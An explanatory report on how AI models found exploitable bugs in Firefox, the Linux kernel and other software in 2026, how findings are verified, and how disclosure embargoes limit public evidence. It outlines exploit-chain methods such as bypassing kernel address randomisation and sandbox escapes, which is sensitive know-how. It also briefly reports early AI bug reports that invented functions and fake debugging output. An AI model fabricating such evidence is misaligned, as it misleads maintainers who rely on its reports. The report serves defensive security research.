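# AI-assisted discovery of exploitable bugs in browser engines and the Linux kernel, and what disclosure embargoes do to the evidence

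## Background: browser engines, kernels, exploitable bugs and disclosure embargoes

In the spring of 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published details of a memory error that had been in Firefox for twenty years. The error was in the code for XSLT, an old language for transforming documents. A lookup function could start a second time before its first run had finished, and the second run discarded a table that the first was still using. Mozilla found the error while searching Firefox for bugs with AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

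Firefox, Chrome, Safari and the Linux kernel are among the most heavily tested programs in the world. AI models now find large numbers of exploitable bugs in them. An exploitable bug is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something it should forbid. Most of these findings stay secret until a fix ships. Readers need some knowledge of how browsers and kernels keep attackers out, and of who learns about a flaw and when, to judge them.

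### How a browser contains a web page

A browser has to run code from untrusted web pages without giving it access to anything else on the machine. The rendering engine reads a page's text and layout instructions and computes what to draw. The JavaScript engine runs the page's code. Chrome uses V8, Safari uses JavaScriptCore and Firefox uses SpiderMonkey.

Mozilla's *SpiderMonkey* documents the Firefox engine. The engine first translates a page's code into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that an interpreter carries out one by one. This is slow, so when a piece of code runs often, a just-in-time (JIT) compiler turns it into machine code while the page is open. The fastest machine code assumes that the script will keep receiving the same kind of data as before. When different data turns up, the engine must abandon the fast code and return to a slower path. If the compiler has wrongly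 left out the check for this, the machine code may treat an ordinary number, chosen by whoever wrote the page, as the address of an object. JIT compilers attract a lot of attention from attackers for this reason.

The same engine runs WebAssembly, a compact binary code format for programs that would be too slow in JavaScript. SpiderMonkey's optimising WebAssembly compiler shares much of its code with its JavaScript compiler. Standalone runtimes execute WebAssembly outside the browser and depend on the same kind of isolation.

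Browser makers expect engines to have flaws, so they split the browser into separate processes. Mozilla's *Process Model* explains that Firefox runs page code in content processes, normally a different one for each site. A sandbox restricts what a content process can do to the rest of the machine. The parent process, which has no sandbox, manages the windows and user profiles, starts the other processes and passes messages between them. Firefox is designed to crash if there is an attempt to load a web page in the parent process. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* describes much the same design for the open-source base of Chrome, where a content process is called a renderer. Content processes send the parent requests for anything they cannot do themselves, so a mistake in how the parent handles those requests can let an attacker escape the sandbox.

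### The kernel and local privilege escalation

The browser runs on top of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which shares out memory, processor time and devices among all the programs on a machine. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, lists what Linux guarantees by default. Ordinary users can keep their files, memory and communications private from one another, and a user without special permissions cannot alter the kernel's memory or bring the machine down. Most of these limits do not apply to root, the administrator account.

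In a local privilege escalation attack, an ordinary user or program gains full root control of a machine. "Local" means the attacker can already run code on that machine, through an account or through a program they have broken into, such as a browser.

Many Linux systems let an ordinary user create a user namespace, an isolated environment in which that user has administrator powers. Those powers don't apply outside the namespace, but they let the user call kernel code that otherwise only an administrator could. An exploit that depends on this access fails on a machine where the administrator has stopped ordinary users from creating user namespaces.

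### Memory errors and logic bugs

Developers write most browser and kernel code in C and C++, languages that do not check whether a program stays inside the memory it has set aside. Writing past the edge of that memory is called an out-of-bounds write. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the Anthropic model found in FreeBSD, a free operating system like Linux. FreeBSD's file-sharing server copied part of an incoming message into a space with 96 bytes of room, but the only length check allowed about 400 bytes. The sender could therefore overwrite up to 304 bytes of adjacent memory with data of their choice.

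In a use-after-free, a program releases a piece of memory and then keeps using it. According to MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, the program may by then have assigned that memory to something else, in which case the old reference points into unrelated data. An attacker who can fill the released memory with their own data controls what the program finds there. The XSLT flaw in Firefox was a use-after-free.

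In a logic bug, the code runs as its programmer wrote it and doesn't corrupt memory, but what it does breaks a rule of the security design. An obvious example is a login function that admits someone without a password. Carlini and colleagues also mention a Linux bug in which the kernel was deliberately written to give an ordinary program one of the kernel's internal addresses.

The standard automated way to find memory errors is fuzzing, which involves running a program on millions of randomly generated inputs and checking for crashes. Fuzzing works best with a sanitizer, a tool that reports invalid memory use while the program runs, even when it would not have caused a crash. AddressSanitizer does this for ordinary programs. The kernel equivalent is KASAN, which detects out-of-bounds and use-after-free errors, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Address Sanitizer (KASAN)*.

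Fuzzers are bad at reaching flaws that need a rare combination of conditions. Carlini and colleagues report a 16-year-old error in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that appears only when one frame has 65,536 slices, far more than the handful in real video. Fuzzers also miss most logic bugs, because these involve no forbidden memory access for a sanitizer to report.

Even a correct sanitizer report can understate the severity of a bug. In November 2024, the fuzzer Syzkaller found a Linux bug that was recorded as an out-of-bounds read because the sanitizer, KASAN, flags the first bad access. The code then wrote to the same location, which is much more serious.

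### From crash to exploit chain

A crash shows that a program has reached a state its developers did not intend, but often nothing more. To get further, an attacker needs a repeatable way to choose what the program reads or overwrites in memory, which security researchers call a primitive. A write primitive becomes a working exploit once the attacker can use it to run their own code or, in a kernel, to change the record of which rights a user holds. When Carlini and colleagues tested models on open-source software, they graded the crashes along these lines, on a five-step scale from a basic crash to complete control over what the program executes next, and very few reached the highest step.

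Attackers face defences at each step. The important one for Linux is kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR), which puts the kernel's code and data at an unpredictable place in memory. An attacker with a write primitive can still overwrite something, but does not know what. To aim the write, they first need another flaw that reveals an address. Several flaws used in sequence like this form an exploit chain.

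Carlini and colleagues outline a Linux exploit chain in which Mythos Preview used one flaw to get round KASLR (the randomisation of the kernel's position in memory), another to read an important kernel record and a third to write into memory that the kernel had already released. It had arranged memory so that the write would land on a suitable object, and the chain gave it root access. FreeBSD does not randomise its kernel's position, which is partly why the single overflow in its file server was enough.

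The kernel developers' threat model classes an address leak on its own as a weakness, not a vulnerability, because it does not let anyone cross a boundary. This is a sensible way to sort bug reports, but kernel exploit chains usually start with an address leak, so a list of vulnerabilities can leave out flaws that attackers want.

Browser chains tend to be longer. A flaw in the JavaScript engine lets the attacker run code inside one site's sandboxed process. A second flaw lets them escape the sandbox, and a third, in the kernel, gives them control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues report a complete chain of this kind, in which visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker write to the kernel. They withheld the details because the browser flaws had no patch.

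"Exploit" can therefore mean very different things. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had reported that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, could turn a few Firefox flaws into exploits, but these worked only in a test environment without the sandbox, and a normal Firefox's defences would have contained them. When Mozilla tests sandbox escapes, it assumes that the attacker already controls the content process and lets the model rewrite the code that runs there. Each is a fair test of one stage of an attack, but an attacker would need both stages to harm a user.

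### Zero-days, CVE numbers and severity ratings

A zero-day is a flaw that the maintainers do not know about or have not yet patched. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that has a patch but is still present on machines that have not installed it. N-days can be more dangerous than zero-days because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. The patch gap is the time between a fix appearing in the source code and reaching users. For open-source software, this gap can begin before any official release because anyone can read the code repository.

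Public flaws usually receive a CVE, an identifier that lets everyone refer to the same problem. CVE counts are not comparable across projects. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, the kernel's CVE team assigns numbers to practically any bug fix that might matter for security, because almost any kernel bug might be exploitable. This makes the kernel's count high, even though the team normally assigns a number only after a fix has entered a stable version. Mozilla's count is low because it bundles the bugs that it finds itself. One identifier from Firefox 150, CVE-2026-6784, covers 154 of them.

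Severity ratings need similar care, because a "high" rating from Mozilla does not prove that anyone has managed to exploit the flaw. Mozilla rates a flaw "high" if normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it, and "moderate" if the victim would also have to take unusual and complex steps. It reserves "critical" for flaws that are technically no worse than high ones but are already public or used by attackers. Mozilla generally rates a flaw by its symptoms, such as a use-after-free report from AddressSanitizer, without first building an exploit. It presumes that someone could exploit the flaw with enough effort, which is prudent for a browser maker.

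### Coordinated disclosure

Publishing a flaw immediately can help attackers exploit it, but telling only the software's maker may mean waiting years for a fix. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the maintainers privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The agreed period of secrecy is called an embargo. From 2021 onwards, Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, gave software makers 90 days, plus 30 days for a finished patch to reach users, as Silvanovich (2026) recounts in *Policy and Disclosure*.

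Anthropic's policy, which governs many of the AI findings of 2026, gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw and withholds the full technical details for 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to update. Suppose Anthropic reported a flaw on 7 April 2026, the day Carlini and colleagues published their assessment. The maintainers would have until 6 July to fix it. If they released the patch that day, Anthropic would withhold the details until 20 August. If they released it on 7 May, Anthropic would withhold them until 21 June. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also lets maintainers who are close to a fix ask for 14 more days, and shortens the target to seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

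Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged in November 2026 that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline. Anthropic gave their maintainers 30 more days. It also shortened the deadlines for reports made from 1 January 2027 to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with a 30-day wait after a patch. Its reports from 2026 stay under the old terms. Project Zero dropped its extra 30 days on 13 November 2026 and will cut the remaining 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

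A browser vendor can limit knowledge of a bug to a small group because it both writes the fix and delivers the update. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports hidden for several months after the fix has shipped, to protect people who are slow to update. The XSLT flaw is public because Mozilla made an exception for it and eleven others.

Linux is more complicated, because most people get their kernel from a distribution, such as Debian or Red Hat, which prepares its own updates. The reporter first writes to the maintainers of the affected code, usually with a copy to the kernel security team, a private group that helps to verify and fix the bug. Once there is a fix, its release can wait up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, under the rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*. (The 2026 text tells reporters to treat any bug they found with AI help as public.)

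The reporter should write to linux-distros, a separate private mailing list where distributions prepare their updates, only after the maintainers have accepted a fix. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* limits secrecy to 14 days, after which the reporter must post to a public list, oss-security, with enough detail for outsiders to fix the flaw too. The 14 days run from the first message to linux-distros, whether or not a fix exists, so a reporter who writes too early may have to publish the flaw before anyone can repair it.

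### What outsiders can check

During an embargo, outsiders have little evidence of a vulnerability beyond the finder's claim. When Carlini and colleagues described Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, and they conceded that the missing details made some of their claims hard to verify. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had reported. For the rest, nobody outside the embargo can readily tell whether a given flaw is real, new, or reachable by an attacker.

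A patch partly changes this. Anyone can then read the fix and, given a proof of concept (an input or program that demonstrates the flaw), run it against the old version. That test can show that the flaw existed, but not how many attempts failed first or how much a person helped the model. The reports and discussions might show this, but the kernel security team keeps them confidential even after an embargo ends, so the finder's own account is often the only one.

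The findings that become public are also unrepresentative. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the exploits they could discuss in April were the simplest ones, which suggests that the public record understated what the model could do. Mozilla, however, picked its twelve reports to show depth and variety, so they probably make the average finding look more interesting than it is.

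## How an AI search produces a finding and how the finding is checked

In Anthropic's search procedure, Carlini and colleagues set up a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection, that holds the source code of the program they want to test and a running copy of it. They then run Mythos Preview in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model run commands and edit files. They give the model a one-paragraph prompt that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."

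The model reads the code, guesses what might be wrong, and runs the program to test the guess. It can add logging or attach a debugger, and it repeats these steps as needed. At the end, it either reports that it found no bug or writes a bug report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce the result.

If hundreds of agents (copies of the model, each working alone with these tools) received the same task, many would find the same bug. Carlini and colleagues therefore point each agent at a different file. Before the search, the model rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while a file that handles logins or reads raw data from the internet might get a 5. The agents start with the highest-rated files. This saves money, but the ratings are the model's guesses, so a file wrongly rated 1 is searched last,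 if at all.

At the end, a new Mythos Preview agent receives the bug report and a request to confirm that the bug is "real and interesting". This step removes bugs that are technically valid but not interesting because they would affect one user in a million. The reviewer is the same model as the finder, so its approval is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic sends the most severe findings to professional human reviewers before telling the maintainers.

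Most runs find nothing important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious one cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

### Mozilla's pipeline

In Anthropic's first search of Firefox, the older Claude Opus 4.6 produced findings faster than people could check them. After twenty minutes, the model reported a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine. According to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, one researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) running the latest Firefox, and two more confirmed it. By the time the researchers had filed the report, the model had found fifty more inputs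 that crashed the engine. Mozilla asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk, without checking each crash first.

Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. In Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead compared the effort of handling them to an incident response.

Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing infrastructure, which already ran Firefox repeatedly and recorded its crashes. At first, engineers watched the model work in a terminal and adjusted the prompts. Once they were satisfied, they spread the work over many short-lived virtual machines, each searching one target file and saving its findings to shared storage. Mozilla chooses the targets using both human judgement and automated signals.

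Mozilla's core instruction tells the model that a given part of the code contains a bug, and that it should find the bug and build a test case. Mozilla does not know whether the bug exists, so without the demand for a test case, the prompt would probably lead the model to invent bugs.

When the model searches for sandbox escapes, it is allowed to change only the code that runs inside the content process. This imitates an attacker who has taken over that process and can make it send messages to the parent process that Firefox would never normally send. If the model could also edit the parent process, it could delete the check it was trying to get past, and the escape would not show a real vulnerability. Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program* applies similar terms to human researchers, paying up to $20,000 for a sandbox escape even if it assumes that the attacker already controls the content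 process.

The logs also record failed attacks. Some earlier sandbox escapes had tampered with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour, so Mozilla froze the prototypes in the parent process. Its engineers later saw the models try to escape this way many times without success. These failures are useful evidence that the defence works, but they don't appear in a list of patched bugs.

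After finding candidate bugs, Mozilla has to remove duplicates, triage the rest (decide which are real and how urgent they are), and write, test and ship fixes. Duplicates can be hard to recognise. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) describes how Google handles bugs in Chrome's V8 engine. Google's AI system, Big Sleep, reviews new code once a day and writes test cases, and a program called ClusterFuzz sorts the crashes and files the reports. ClusterFuzz identifies duplicates by the list of functions that were running at the time of the crash, so it can miss them when one flaw crashes the engine in slightly different places. In May 2026 it filed a bug and closed it later the same day because the test case had stopped working, most likely because an engineer had fixed the same flaw under another report.

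Big Sleep filed 441 reports on V8 from April to September 2026. Only 95 were labelled "vulnerability", partly because the system had at first found many configuration problems with little effect on real users. After removing duplicates, intended behaviour and reports that never led to a fix, Groß counted 45. The reports from Fuzzilli, a conventional fuzzer, fell by about the same proportion, from 316 to 37, so AI does not explain most of this reduction.

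Fixing the bugs requires human labor. 何 (2026) reported in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that more than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort in the spring, and that by November security fixes took up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, compared with about 10% a year earlier. Firefox also moved to a faster release cycle in September, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. The faster cycle shortens the wait between a fix and the update that carries it.

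### Why running tests reduced false alarms

Mozilla had tried language models on Firefox before, with much worse results. In those trials, models such as GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk code and pointed out possible vulnerabilities but did not run anything. The trials showed some promise, but Mozilla found that the high rate of false positives made the method impractical on a large scale.

Suppose a model finds a function that copies data without checking its length. The function may still be safe because every part of the program that calls it checks the length first. A model that only reads code can miss those checks and write a convincing report, which an engineer then has to trace all the callers to refute. A model with a harness has to build an input that makes the program misbehave. If the callers check the length, the input has no effect, and the model can drop the finding without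 taking up an engineer's time.

Mozilla does not give a false-positive rate for either method. It credits the improvement to both better models and better harnesses, so its experience cannot show how much came from running tests.

The clearest figure comes from Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 Firefox reports were true positives, and that tools like AddressSanitizer "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". "True positive" here means only that the crash was real. Ben Asher and colleagues describe the same reports and say that not all of them turned out to be relevant to security; they count 22 vulnerabilities among the 112.

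Maintainers of other projects have had the same experience. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) shows an early AI report on curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, that blamed a function that did not exist and included an invented debugging session. Test output in a report is therefore not evidence until the recipient runs the test. By October 2026 such fabrications had become uncommon, but the reports were still "often wrong about security", and each one took hours or days to assess. ISRG, the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, likewise found in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that AI reports usually contained a real bug but commonly misjudged its severity or whether anyone could exploit it.

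Under Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), outside researchers too must now submit a simple, reproducible test case to earn a reward. The test case can be, for example, one that fails on a version of Firefox built with AddressSanitizer.

### Levels of confirmation

"Confirmed" can mean several things, from a second opinion on a report to a complete attack.

| Level | What it proves | What it leaves open |
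|---|---|---|
| Plausible report | A person or model has a specific theory about a flaw | Whether the flaw exists |
| Sanitizer crash | The program makes a forbidden memory access on a given input | Whether an attacker could supply that input, or gain anything by it |
| Reproduction by an outside firm | The result does not depend on the finder's machine | Whether the flaw is new, and whether the maintainer will treat it as a security problem |
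| Acceptance by the maintainer | People who know the code agree that the flaw is real | Whether an attacker could exploit it |
| Working exploit on a reduced target | The flaw gives an attacker real power when some defences are missing | Whether the attack could get past those defences |
| Working exploit with all defences on | The attack works on a system configured like the one in the test | How reliable it is, and whether it works on other systems |

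A finding can skip levels. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-CM0TCREP · torvalds/linux* describes a use-after-free in epoll, the part of Linux that lets a program wait for activity on many files or connections at once. Anthropic's first report to the kernel's maintainers, in March 2026, already included a working exploit. The maintainer rated the flaw's severity high, though no outside firm has rated it. The Anthropic researcher who reported it admitted to not fully understanding the exploit, but said its behaviour was easy to verify by testing. Exploits are such good evidence because anyone with the right machine can run one and see whether it gives them root access.

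Anthropic hires the outside firms that reproduce its findings, so their checks are not fully independent. In the glossary to its running totals, Anthropic (2026) counts a finding as a true positive if the firm confirms that it is real, even if it is a duplicate or the maintainer will not fix it.

In Anthropic's glossary, "acknowledged by maintainer" means only that the maintainer has responded, so it is weaker evidence than acceptance. A patch is better evidence, although maintainers have other reasons to write one. Mozilla, for instance, fixes some low-severity bugs to make the code correct or add another layer of defence.

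There is a large gap between a crash and an exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a test that divides the path from reaching a V8 bug to controlling the whole V8 process into 16 capabilities. Software checks each one. For the harder ones, it repeats the exploit with memory arranged differently each time, so a model can't pass by memorising an address.

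Tests differ in which defences they leave on. ExploitBench keeps the V8 sandbox on, a barrier inside the engine that confines the memory holding a page's objects. ExploitGym, another test that Cheng and colleagues describe, switches off such protections in its standard setting, including the randomisation of the Linux kernel's position in memory. Two models that each "exploited a V8 bug" may therefore have faced different defences.

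A claim that an exploit ran with all defences enabled needs checking. Carlini and colleagues write that every exploit they discuss ran on a fully hardened system with all defences enabled, but parts of their account do not fit this. According to a footnote, the Firefox exploits ran against an imitation of a content process, without the browser's process sandbox. The two Linux exploits that they explain at length need an administrative permission that most hardened machines withhold from ordinary users. They also expect that compiling the kernel with different settings would break the details of both. These conditions limit how many real machines the exploits would work on, though they do not make the exploits fake.

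### Bugs that a sanitizer cannot confirm

Sanitizers don't detect most logic bugs. One flaw that Mozilla fixed let a compromised content process send any image to the parent process as wallpaper, which the parent would then decode outside the sandbox. Nothing crashes when this happens, but the parent should not decode untrusted images because a flaw in the image decoder could let an attacker escape the sandbox. To confirm the bug, someone has to know that rule and agree that the code breaks it.

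Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect check does not work for logic bugs. They say Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does, and they list several ways it found to bypass a login. But they give no false-positive rate, and the login flaws were unpatched at the time, so readers could not check the findings. The claim about logic bugs therefore deserves less confidence than the one about memory errors.

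Ben Asher and colleagues use the term "task verifier" for any trusted tool, such as a sanitizer, that reports whether a model has achieved its goal. For a login flaw, a different verifier could partly substitute for a sanitizer by putting a secret behind the login and checking whether the model can retrieve it without a password. But somebody has to write a check like this for each security rule, whereas AddressSanitizer works on almost any C or C++ program.

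A race is a flaw that appears only when two parts of a program act on the same data in an unlucky order. That order can change from one run to the next, so a sanitizer can miss the flaw. KASAN, the kernel's sanitizer, caught the epoll race that Mythos Preview found within seconds. It usually misses Bad Epoll, a second race in the same code, whose window is only about six instructions wide. The model missed Bad Epoll too. Jaeyoung Chung, who found it, suspects that the model lacked the evidence to report it, in an account that Schaumann (2026) posted under the title *CVE-2026-46242 ("Bad Epoll") local privilege escalation on Linux, including Android*.

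Chung admits that this is a guess, but a harness that discards whatever it can't reproduce will discard some real bugs along with the false alarms. The 112 confirmed Firefox reports don't show how many flaws the model suspected and dropped.

The difficulty of checking also affects which bugs people look for. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because these errors are easy to verify. The large share of memory errors among published AI findings is therefore poor evidence that models are worse at finding logic bugs.

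### Whether to build exploits to judge severity

Mozilla gives two reasons for rating memory errors by their symptoms instead of building exploits. Engineers who try to work out whether a bug is exploitable may wrongly conclude that it is not, and the analysis takes time they could spend finding and fixing other bugs. Mozilla's bounty programme also does not require outside researchers to develop a full exploit.

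Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to write exploits for the bugs it found so that they could report the most severe ones first. One bug was an overflow in FreeBSD's file-sharing server. From the source code alone, they say, they might have thought that stack canaries made it unexploitable. A canary is a value that the compiler places next to a buffer in memory. The program checks it before leaving the function, and stops if an overflow has changed it. But FreeBSD used a compiler setting that adds canaries only to functions containing arrays of characters, and this buffer was an array of integers, so it had no canary. This became clear only when the model tried to write an exploit and succeeded.

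This is a good argument against dismissing a bug because some defence ought to stop it. It is a weaker argument against Mozilla, which does not dismiss bugs for that reason. Under Mozilla's rule, engineers would treat an overflow like this as exploitable as soon as a sanitizer reported it, without having to consider canaries.

A failed attempt to exploit a bug is also a poor reason to lower its rating, because a later model may succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 turned very few of its Firefox bugs into exploits. A month after Anthropic published that result, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had exploited the same bugs many times, again without the browser's sandbox. By October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) had shown that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, could attack six recent Firefox releases by working backwards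 from published fixes. Mozilla's assumption that any memory error might be exploitable looks more reasonable as models improve.

Exploits are more useful to maintainers who have too few people to handle their reports. Stenberg spends hours or days on assessment, mostly deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability, and a working exploit shows that it is. One of the Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe took half a day and cost less than $1,000 in model use, so an exploit need not be expensive. A maintainer could reasonably move a bug up the queue if an exploit works and leave it where it is if the attempt fails. Mozilla needs exploits less because it has enough engineers to fix even the bugs that might turn out to be harmless.

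## Patched bugs in Firefox

Firefox has the fullest public record of AI-found bugs. Mozilla's engineers confirmed and rated the bugs themselves, and they made a few of the reports public months earlier than they normally would.

### The search with Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic turned to Firefox because it needed a harder test. By late 2025, its model Claude Opus 4.5 could solve nearly every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Ben Asher and colleagues therefore collected old Firefox CVEs and asked the newer Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce them in old versions of the browser. It reproduced a high percentage, but the CVEs were public, so the model might have seen some of them in its training data.

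The researchers next had the model search the current version of Firefox, because a bug that nobody has reported cannot be in the training data. The search took two weeks in January 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reports Claude Opus 4.6 Discovered 22 New Vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026). They started with the JavaScript engine because it runs untrusted code from web pages and they could analyse it separately from the rest of the browser. The model reported its first use-after-free there after about twenty minutes. It then searched other parts of the browser, covering nearly 6,000 C++ files in all, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports.

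Twenty-two of those reports became CVEs. Mozilla rated 14 of them high, and Anti-Abuse's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.6 Helps Uncover 22 Firefox Flaws* lists the rest as seven moderate and one low. The other 90 reports described bugs that were not security-sensitive. Some were assertion failures, in which a program stops because one of its internal checks has failed. Fuzzers often find those. VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 helped uncover 22 Firefox vulnerabilities* reports that others were logic errors Mozilla's fuzzers had not caught. Mozilla shipped most of the fixes in Firefox 148 on 24 February.

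Anthropic said that the 14 high-severity flaws equaled almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025. A chart it published also shows that the 22 vulnerabilities were more than all sources had reported in any single month of that year. Mozilla's graph, however, shows 20 to 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic counted CVEs and Mozilla counted bugs, since one Mozilla CVE could cover many bugs at the time. If so, the comparison with 2025 makes the model's contribution look larger than it was.

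### 271 bugs in Firefox 150

Mozilla first used Opus 4.6 in its own search pipeline to look for sandbox escapes, and found many unknown vulnerabilities. When Mozilla got access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers only had to swap in the new model. Firefox 150, released in the week of 21 April 2026, contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found in the first trial of Mythos Preview, according to the Mozilla announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

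Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes an existing debate over whether the model was a real turning point or Anthropic was building hype. The 271 fixes are strong evidence that the model finds many real bugs, because the people who confirmed the bugs also had to fix them.

The patched bugs are weaker evidence of how much Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6. Outsiders ran the first search, which found 22 vulnerabilities, while Mozilla ran the second, which found 271, with its own testing machines and engineers who knew the code. The twelvefold increase may therefore not be due to the model alone, and a fair comparison would need both models in the same pipeline, working on the same files. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the 271, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds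 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*. On that account, the new model changed how many such bugs a team could find in a few weeks.

Readers were confused when they compared the figure of 271 bugs with Mozilla's security advisory, the public list of flaws fixed in a release. SecurityWeek found just over 40 CVEs in the advisory for Firefox 150, only three of them credited to Claude. It reasonably inferred that many of the 271 bugs were probably minor, or not serious enough for a public CVE, but Mozilla later reported that two-thirds of them were high severity.

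The 271 bugs did not get individual CVEs because Mozilla grouped the flaws it found internally into "rollup" CVEs. Firefox 150 had three of these, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total, 316, is 45 more than 271 because Mozilla's security team was also finding bugs by fuzzing, by manual inspection and with other models. A search of the advisory for Claude's name would have found only three CVEs, none of them among the 271. Anthropic's researchers had reported those three flaws about two months earlier, in separate work.

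A third figure, 423, is the number of security bugs that Mozilla fixed in all its April releases. It consists of the 271, another 111 that Mozilla found internally and 41 that outsiders reported. Mozilla says that the 111 split roughly into thirds, which gives these approximate figures:

| How the bug was found | Fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
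| Other models in Mozilla's pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

Mozilla's AI pipeline accounts for about four-fifths of the April fixes. The share found with AI could be higher, because outside researchers use these models too. The previous monthly record was 76, set in March, according to The Decoder. Fuzzing and other older techniques still accounted for about 37 fixes in April, more than the total for a typical month in 2025.

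### Four of the opened reports

Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla opened twelve bug reports to the public. Four of them show how different the flaws were.

The first bug was in the JIT compiler's handling of WebAssembly. A WebAssembly program can create a struct, a small record with several fields, whose memory the browser's garbage collector frees once nothing uses it. The engine has to fill in a new struct's fields before the program can read them. JIT compilers save time by removing work that doesn't affect the result, but a faulty equality check caused the compiler to remove that step for a struct that was still in use. The program could then read whatever the memory had held before. An attacker who controlled that leftover data could get the engine to accept a fake object, and through it potentially read and write any memory inside the sandboxed content process, but not outside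 it.

In the second bug, Firefox's JavaScript engine treated a number as the address of an object. The engine stores each value in 64 bits. The standard format for fractional numbers reserves a huge range of bit patterns for NaN ("not a number"), the result of, for example, dividing zero by zero. NaN needs only one pattern, so the engine uses spare ones for other kinds of value, including object addresses. This is safe as long as the engine first converts every NaN that comes from outside to the ordinary pattern.

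A Firefox content process could send the parent process a NaN with an unusual bit pattern, which the parent would read as the address of an object. An attacker who had already taken over the content process could therefore plant a fake object in the parent, which has no sandbox. Mozilla describes this as a primitive for a sandbox escape.

The third bug was the twenty-year-old error in XSLT. Its lookup function, `key()`, kept its entries in a hash table, which spreads them across a block of memory so the program can find them quickly. When the program reorganises the table, it can move the entries to a new block and release the old one. If `key()` started again before its first run had finished, the second run could trigger this move while the first still held the address of an entry in the old block. The first run would then read released memory, which an attacker might have filled with other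 data. Mozilla fixed several other high-severity flaws in XSLT.

The fourth bug was in Firefox's handling of tables on web pages. A page can use the `rowspan` attribute to make one cell stretch over several rows, and a value of 0 extends the cell to the end of its section of the table. Firefox stored the number of rows in 16 bits, which can hold values up to 65,535, and it capped larger values. A page could get around the cap by giving a cell a `rowspan` of 0 and then adding more than 65,535 rows. The count would overflow, and the layout code would use a wrong number. Mozilla's short description does not cover what an attacker could do next, but code that relies on a wrong count can easily read or write outside the memory it has allocated.

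### Why fuzzers missed these bugs

Mozilla notes that its own staff and outside researchers had fuzzed the WebAssembly code extensively, and that fuzzers had missed the `rowspan` bug for years even though its test case is extremely small. Mozilla does not explain why fuzzing missed either bug, or why the XSLT bug survived for twenty years. Fuzzers probably missed the `rowspan` bug because it needs two unusual conditions at once. A random generator might often produce a `rowspan` of 0, but it would rarely put that cell in a table with more than 65,535 rows, and neither condition is harmful without the other.

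Another of the twelve was a 15-year-old bug in the `<legend>` element, which captions a group of form fields. To trigger it, the model had to combine three mechanisms from distant parts of the browser: a limit on how deeply functions can call one another, properties that a script had added to an object, and the process for clearing up unused objects. A fuzzer that varies its input at random is unlikely to produce this combination, but a model that has read the code can work towards it.

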